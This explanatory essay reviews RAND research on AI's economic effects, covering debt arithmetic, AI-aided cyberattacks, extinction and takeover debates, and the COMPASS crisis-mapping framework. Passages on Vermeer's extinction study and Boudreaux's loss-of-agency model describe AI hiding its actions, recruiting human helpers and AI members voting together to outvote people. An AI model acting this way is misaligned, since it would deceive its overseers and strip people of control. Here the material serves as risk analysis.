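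Forecasts vary widely. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three paths to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15 percent a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Output would have to rise by a third to offset that fall and keep total pay steady, which takes just over two years at 15 percent annual growth. Total pay could therefore recover even while millions of people earned no wages.

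Much of AI's potential economic gain comes from autonomy. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025, RAND) compared economies that use AI only as a tool with economies that let AI agents do research. Where agents made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, the growth advantage reached 25 percentage points or more by 2045. Partial use of agents brought much smaller gains. If these results are right, countries that adopt AI slowly and cautiously will give up substantial growth, and governments will find it hard to favour caution for long.

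### The federal debt

The volume's case for optimism about the federal debt depends on economic growth. In *The silent wager*, a paper from the research arm of the German state bank KfW, Bales (2026) explains how growth shrinks the debt relative to GDP without spending cuts. Because tax rates rise with income, revenue grows faster than the economy, while much government spending depends on the age of the population and barely responds to growth. Bales adds that wasted investment in technology would limit the effect.

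RAND budget researchers have since described how this could fail. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, Price and Suresh (2026) consider four scenarios, which vary by whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost. They apply each scenario to an economy in which AI replaces all human labour and to one in which it displaces 10 percent of the workforce. They find that federal revenue is highly vulnerable. Even if displaced workers later find similar pay, the shock to the budget is equivalent to that of a recession.

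If AI companies charge monopoly prices, most of the lost wages become profits, which the government taxes more lightly. Corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the taxes on labour. If AI is cheap, competition eliminates those profits too, and falling prices could reduce tax receipts even when the economy produces as much as before. Price and Suresh note that 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024 came from individual and payroll taxes. That figure overstates the dependence on wages, since individuals also pay income tax on dividends and capital gains. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a later brief by Price, Martineau and Wenger (2026), estimates that taxes on labour make up about two-thirds of revenue and that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of working hours over 15 years, with highly paid workers hit hardest.

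A simple formula shows where the hopeful and the gloomy results part. If d is this year's debt as a share of GDP, next year's is

d × (1 + r)/(1 + g) + p,

where r is the interest rate on the debt, g is the growth of GDP in dollars, and p is the deficit before interest. Take a debt of 100 percent of GDP, an interest rate of 3.5 percent and a deficit of 2 percent. These invented inputs give the following results.

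| Case | Debt after one year (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| No AI boost, growth of 3.5% | 102.0 |
| AI raises growth to 5% | 100.6 |
| Growth of 5%, but lost wages cost 0.6% of GDP in tax | 101.2 |
| The same, with interest at 4.5% | 102.1 |

The tax loss assumes that taxes on labour bring in 12 percent of GDP, that labour income falls by a tenth relative to GDP, and that taxes on profits recover half of the lost revenue. In the last case, the debt ends up slightly higher than it would have been without AI, even though the economy grew faster. Applying the new interest rate to the whole debt at once is a simplification, but higher rates are a real possibility. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, lists higher rates, longer lives and more defence spending among the effects of an AI boom, but still finds that the growth rate has by far the largest effect on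 deficits.

Estimates with realistic numbers show the same pattern. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that rapid productivity growth with full employment would leave the debt at 100.3 percent of GDP in 2035, about where it is now. If people leave the workforce and the government pays them about $5,500 a year in support, the debt would rise to around 108 percent. For comparison, the Congressional Budget Office projection cited in the Brookings paper has the debt reaching 175 percent by 2056.

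Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, consider four scenarios rather than choosing between these futures. The scenarios combine faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income going to capital owners in different ways. In the most favorable one, which they describe in World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, everyone gains proportionally from AI. They conclude that policies that work across several scenarios would be especially valuable.

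The disagreement is therefore mostly about what happens to the people AI replaces. If most of them find work at similar pay and output grows quickly, the 2025 volume's optimism about the debt is reasonable. If they don't, the result depends on how heavily the government taxes profits and how much it spends on support. Price and Suresh also expect job losses to reduce economic activity, because most households pay for their consumption out of wages. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, however, output rises sharply despite high unemployment. The volume can't settle the disagreement, because its researchers say they can observe little of the labour market.

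### AI-aided cyberattacks

Welburn has published much less about AI and security. RAND lists cyber risk as part of his broader portfolio, separate from his current focus on AI. In Barron's, he and Nygaard mention grave risks to national security only as one of the claims people make about AI. Applying his network and deterrence models to AI-aided cyberattacks is therefore an inference from his work, and he may not share it.

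The easiest effect to model is more frequent attacks. In the invented economy of three firms, a software flaw that cost every firm 10 percent of its sales caused 84.6 in total lost sales. If attackers exploit such a flaw with a probability of 2 percent a year, the expected annual loss is 1.7. If AI helps them find flaws and doubles that probability, the expected loss rises to 3.4, although the network hasn't changed.

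AI could also change the network by giving firms a new shared supplier. Suppose the three firms all depend on one AI provider, and each loses 0.2 percent of its sales for every 1 percent drop in the provider's output. An attack that halves the provider's output then directly cuts each firm's sales by 10 percent and leads to the same 84.6 in lost sales, without touching the firms' own computers.

AI coding tools could introduce new flaws into financial firms' software. Software engineering is the most mature use of AI in finance, fully deployed at 42 percent of firms in the Cambridge survey, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that AI now writes too much code too quickly for people to review it effectively. If popular coding tools repeat the same mistake at many firms, an attacker who finds it could get into all of them. The centre also found that 48 percent of respondents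 counted hostile uses of AI among their top concerns.

AI's effect on deterrence depends on whether it makes attackers harder to identify. In the earlier example based on the model by Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, the more accurate alarm kept the attack rate to about 11 percent. If AI helps attackers hide, so that this alarm detects 60 percent of attacks instead of 90, the rate rises to 16 percent. If it also helps them imitate others, and the chance of a false alarm rises from 10 to 30 percent, the rate is about 36 percent. Defenders have AI too, and if it improved the alarm to detect 95 percent of attacks with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the rate would fall to about 6 percent. The model applies to attackers who fear retaliation, so it fits governments better than criminal gangs.

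Slow adoption offers little protection here because a bank has to satisfy its auditors and regulators before an AI agent can touch customer accounts, while a criminal group can start using one the same day. A few capable groups can do serious damage. Others at RAND have focused on preparing for disruption. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive national AI strategy as AI agents spread through complex economic and technical systems. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, draws on 26 policy games in which participants dealt with severe economic disruption from AI. Such games can expose gaps in a government's plans but can't show how likely the disruption is.

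AI can help defenders find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Large firms can afford to use it this way, but their smaller suppliers may take much longer to start. In Welburn's network models, a supplier's losses also reach its customers, however well those customers have protected themselves.

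## How severe Welburn thinks AI risk is and what policies he proposes

On a RAND panel with four colleagues in early 2024, Welburn described a worst case for AI in which the owners of capital would hold the newest technology, all the wealth and all the decision-making, according to RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024). But he expected humanity to come through the "technological shock" eventually. His starting point was the inequality that already existed in 2023, according to The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*. He also worried that AI could entrench racial and gender prejudice and make it harder for people to get ahead.

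The panel split over existential risk, the danger that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. Welburn and Nidhi Kalra didn't think AI currently posed an irreversible threat, and they pointed to humanity's long record of overcoming serious challenges. Jeff Alstott and Benjamin Boudreaux thought AI threatened humanity's future. Edward Geist was unsure.

Humanity's record of survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to discuss a disaster that had ended it. The record is better evidence about recoverable shocks, such as machines replacing whole trades, but even those can last a long time. A speaker on RAND's *Expert Insights* podcast said Britain needed 50 to 75 years of reforms, including limits on child labour and new rights for workers, to shape the effects of industrial technology. Welburn's forecast could be right even if many people who lost their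 jobs early in the transition never saw the recovery.

### Weapons, extinction and lost control

Alstott, who directed RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy, worried most about biological weapons. He argued that lack of knowledge used to hold attackers back, that they no longer need much specialised material or equipment, and that AI could supply the knowledge. He expected the same pattern with chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons.

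An invented example shows how wider access to knowledge could raise the risk of a pandemic. Suppose 1,000 people are able to start one, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year. The annual risk is about 0.1 percent. If AI raises the number of capable people to 100,000, the risk rises to about 9.5 percent. This assumes that the newcomers are as likely to try and to succeed as the original 1,000, but difficult laboratory work might still stop many of them. The danger hardly depends on who owns AI companies, so a fairer distribution of wealth would do little to reduce it.

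In May 2025, RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three started with the hypothesis that no scenario would conclusively lead to extinction, then looked for counterexamples in nuclear war, disease and climate change.

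Firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming wouldn't make the whole planet uninhabitable, but releasing a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would.

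Vermeer's team concluded that AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to recruit human helpers and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. If each independently had a 10 percent chance, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. They probably aren't independent, since a system that can deceive people for years would also be better at gaining control of factories. If the goal had a 10 percent chance and each further requirement had a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones were met, the chance of all four would be 1.25 percent.

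These probabilities are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on whether dangerous abilities arrive together. Vermeer considers extinction very hard to bring about, but not absurd. He opposes shutting AI down because people care a lot about its likely benefits. That explains why a shutdown would be unpopular, but it doesn't show that the benefits justify the risk.

Welburn was not on Vermeer's team, and there is no evidence that he contributed to RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which RAND's profile of him doesn't mention. However, Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025) cite the assessment in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* when they warn that AI could destabilise economies, governments and critical infrastructure and disempower many people.

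Boudreaux feared a slow catastrophe that would weaken institutions and people's agency, their ability to set and pursue their own goals. He and the RAND mathematician Alvin Moon later modelled this loss of agency using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he describes three ways it could happen: automation can remove people from decisions, AI systems can in effect become members of the groups that decide, or AI can control which options people see.

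To illustrate the second of these, suppose a committee of nine people decides by majority and keeps adding AI members, which always vote together. With eight AI members, the nine people can still pass anything they all agree on. With nine, they can't pass anything without an AI vote, and with ten, the AI members can outvote them, even though no single addition looks drastic.

Boudreaux thinks such a loss could be irreversible. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing the systems would be costly. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess what each new model might do to human decision-making. Possible warning signs include people overriding AI recommendations less often and having less time to decide.

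The concentration of power that Welburn fears could take away people's means of recovering from it, which is a serious challenge to his optimism. British workers were able to strike for better conditions and, once they had the vote, elect governments that would improve them. If AI replaces most workers, strikes will cost employers little. If it also controls which options voters and officials see, elections may change less.

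### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of US income has declined since the 1970s, which gives some support to his worry about concentration. But most of that decline came before firms adopted generative AI, so it doesn't show that AI has begun to concentrate income.

Labor's share of income could fall much faster, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where it drops from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. The effect on inequality would depend on who owns the capital. If the richest tenth of households receive 30 percent of all wages and 70 percent of all capital income, this drop would raise their share of total income from 46 to 52 percent. If they received only half of capital income, their share would rise from 38 to 41 percent.

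Governments could therefore limit the harm through taxes and ownership even if they had little control over the technology. Welburn expects a difficult transition, not the extinction that would give policymakers good reason to try to stop AI development. The policies he has worked on are meant to help governments manage that transition while adoption continues.

Sytsma and colleagues ran their crisis games between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that artificial general intelligence could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. The researchers concluded that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. Hundreds of economists wrote in an open letter that institutions "must act now", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act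 now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Computer scientists and some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed it.

### COMPASS and an imagined crash

COMPASS (Comprehensive Mapping Protocol for Anticipating and Adapting to Systemic Shocks) has five steps. Users identify the disruptor, map its primary and secondary impacts, list the people and organisations affected, decide which outcomes matter and what policy should achieve, and then choose responses.

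In the conference talk *AI Adoption & Systemic Shocks*, Welburn (2025) presented COMPASS using an imagined financial crisis set in March 2030. The slides are public but labeled "do not cite," so the details are provisional. The crisis is Welburn's, but its division into the five steps and the examples of actors, objectives and responses are illustrations.

The first step, naming the disruptor, is harder than it sounds. In Welburn's scenario, by 2030 AI agents make 92 percent of trades, trading costs have fallen by 64 percent, and markets have been calm for 18 months. Then a cyberattack hits the wholesale payments system, which banks use for large transfers. An analyst who treats the attack as the disruptor will probably recommend better payment security, while one who treats AI adoption as the disruptor will look for weaknesses that any shock could expose.

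The primary impacts are delayed payments, failed messages and online rumours. The secondary impacts come from the trading systems. Strategy convergence makes them sell together, and model drift makes their predictions less reliable because the market no longer behaves as it did in their training data. Shares that seemed easy to sell have few buyers once everyone wants to sell, which is called a "liquidity illusion". The trouble spreads to other assets, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls by 18.7 percent, its worst drop since 1987.

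Those affected would include banks, investment funds, retirement savers, the operator of the payments system, the suppliers of the AI models and several regulators. Their interests would differ. A saver might accept slightly higher trading costs in exchange for a safer market, while a firm that makes money from cheap, rapid trading might not.

For the fourth step, a government might aim to keep payments moving and prevent forced sales while preserving as much of the savings in trading costs as possible. These objectives conflict when the cheapest system is also the one every firm uses. COMPASS can make this conflict explicit, but officials still have to decide how much efficiency to give up.

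In the final step, they compare responses. The formula for the total fall in a sell-off is s/(1 − k), where s is the initial fall and k is the strength of the feedback. If k is about 0.89, an initial fall of 2 percent becomes a total fall of 18.7 percent. Halving the initial fall would reduce the total to about 9.3 percent. Lowering k to 0.7, perhaps by making funds' strategies more varied, would reduce it to about 6.7 percent. Under these assumptions, more varied strategies would help more than a payments system that halved the initial fall, though they might also be harder to achieve.

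Trading halts fail to stop the decline in Welburn's scenario. US exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7 percent and again at 13 percent, and they close for the day at 20 percent. A one-day fall of 18.7 percent would trigger both pauses without closing the market. A pause gives people time to check a rumour or find buyers, but it achieves little if the same AI systems resume trading with the same instructions.

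Regulation could make convergence worse. Welburn warns in his slides that oversight may favour standardised AI products that comply with the rules. If regulators approved only a few trading models, each might be safer on its own, but more firms would use the same model. Regulators would need to test how the approved models behaved together, for example by simulating a crisis in which all the models received the same false news.

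COMPASS would probably help officials notice such connections, but nobody has published a test of whether it improves their decisions. RAND issued it as a working paper, a format for sharing findings and seeking informal review. A simple test would be to give several groups of officials the same crisis, let only some use COMPASS, and have independent experts compare the plans without knowing which groups had used it.

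Mapping in advance also has limits. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee how failures will interact. Jackson expects AI agents to cause "normal accidents" of this kind, and advises countries to judge AI by its benefits minus the harm from accidents. If he is right, governments should also fund measures that help in many crises, such as spare capacity and backup systems, even when no map shows exactly where they will need them.

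### Rules that change with AI's abilities

Buenaventura and colleagues recommend fitting policy to what AI can do and updating it as those abilities change. They want policymakers to evaluate AI's risks, benefits and uncertainties systematically in each sector, and to use COMPASS to understand how risks spread. They suggest policy responses for each of the four sectors they studied, and intend the AI Capabilities Framework to be useful in other sectors.

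Welburn's slides set out the framework's five levels:

| Level | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Understand language and complete basic tasks |
| 2 | Reason and solve problems better |
| 3 | Operate autonomously for sustained periods |
| 4 | Create and innovate |
| 5 | Replicate a whole organisation |

In finance, the important boundary is between levels 2 and 3, and Welburn warns that existing rules may be inadequate for level 3. If a banker approves a recommendation drafted by an AI system, a regulator can hold the banker responsible. But if an agent trades for weeks without approval, the regulator may need to limit what it can buy, monitor it continuously and have a reliable way to stop it. Welburn also considers auditing and transparency essential where biased systems could affect lending, which can happen at much lower levels.

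The lending example shows why a system's ability alone is a poor measure of its danger. A simple program that wrongly rejects 1 percent of 10 million loan applications harms 100,000 people, while a far more capable agent managing one small fund might harm a few hundred. Regulators would need to consider how widely firms use a system as well as its level of ability. This fits Welburn's view that the pace of adoption matters most for policy.

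### Working backwards from 2045

Lempert, Welburn and their co-authors tried a different approach, called backcasting, at a one-day workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute organised in Washington in June 2024. Participants started from a desired future and worked backwards to the steps that could lead to it. The organisers deliberately left out doomsday scenarios and asked how powerful AI might create a future that most people would want.

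The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. They split into two groups, each with a scenario for 2045. In "Rising Choir", humanoid robots do more than 95 percent of daily tasks, the world economy has grown twentyfold, and billions of people take part in decisions through an AI system that gathers their opinions. In "The Singularis", people with AI enhancements live peacefully alongside people without them, and everyone works ten hours a week.

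Each group imagined that it had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how the world had got there. Participants spent much of the morning questioning the scenarios. The Rising Choir group doubted that AI would raise productivity so much, and the Singularis group pointed out that many people get satisfaction and status from work.

Historians from the institute presented three cases from the 19th and early 20th centuries: machines that displaced workers, the booms and busts that accompanied technologies such as electricity, and the power of monopolies. The first case included the "Engels pause", a period when Britain's economy grew but real wages barely rose.

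The afternoon discussions were broader. The Rising Choir group considered how institutions built for the 20th century might have to change, and whether communities could manage shared resources without central control. The other group discussed regulation and investment. Lempert and colleagues think the history helped cause this shift, but the groups might have moved on to larger questions after lunch anyway. There was no comparison group without the history, and most participants already had some connection to RAND or the institute.

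The authors present the workshop as a pilot and call for formal evaluation. They suggest surveying participants before and after, analysing what they say, and comparing workshops with and without the historical cases. They also want participants to write their own scenarios and organisers to invite a wider range of people.

The policy ideas came mainly from the participants. Many expected AI to concentrate economic power, and they worried that monopolies could form too quickly for traditional competition law to stop them. They also saw a systemic risk in relying on a few providers of cloud computing or data storage, as Welburn and Strong had argued about Amazon. Some suggested that governments might eventually treat AI services as essential utilities, with rules to keep them affordable, reliable and open to everyone.

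Participants in the Singularis group wanted more flexible regulation but doubted that governments had the expertise to provide it. Universities couldn't afford to reproduce the results of commercial laboratories, and many leading researchers had moved to industry, so governments depended on the companies for technical advice. Some participants suspected that large companies had proposed licensing partly to keep out competitors. Utility regulation may similarly make it harder for rivals to replace a dominant provider if the government sets rules around that provider.

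Participants also discussed international cooperation, which could keep countries from adopting incompatible rules and a few powerful organisations from dominating AI. They recognised that governments currently tend to prefer deals between two countries. Lempert and colleagues suggest inviting people connected with the United Nations, the G20 and the OECD to future workshops, which might show whether these ideas appeal to the officials who would have to negotiate them.

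None of this fully addresses Welburn's fear about the owners of capital. Competition between AI companies may lower prices, but it won't spread wealth much if the same rich households own shares in all of them. Both scenarios for 2045 include a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, so they assume that society has already found a way to share the gains. The Singularis group asked in the morning how a society with little paid work would distribute its wealth, but the workshop produced no detailed plan.

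There is no public sign that a government or company outside RAND has adopted COMPASS or this form of backcasting. The sector report recommends COMPASS, but Welburn co-wrote that report. Governments were debating competition rules and international cooperation on AI before the workshop, so later action on either would be weak evidence of the workshop's influence.
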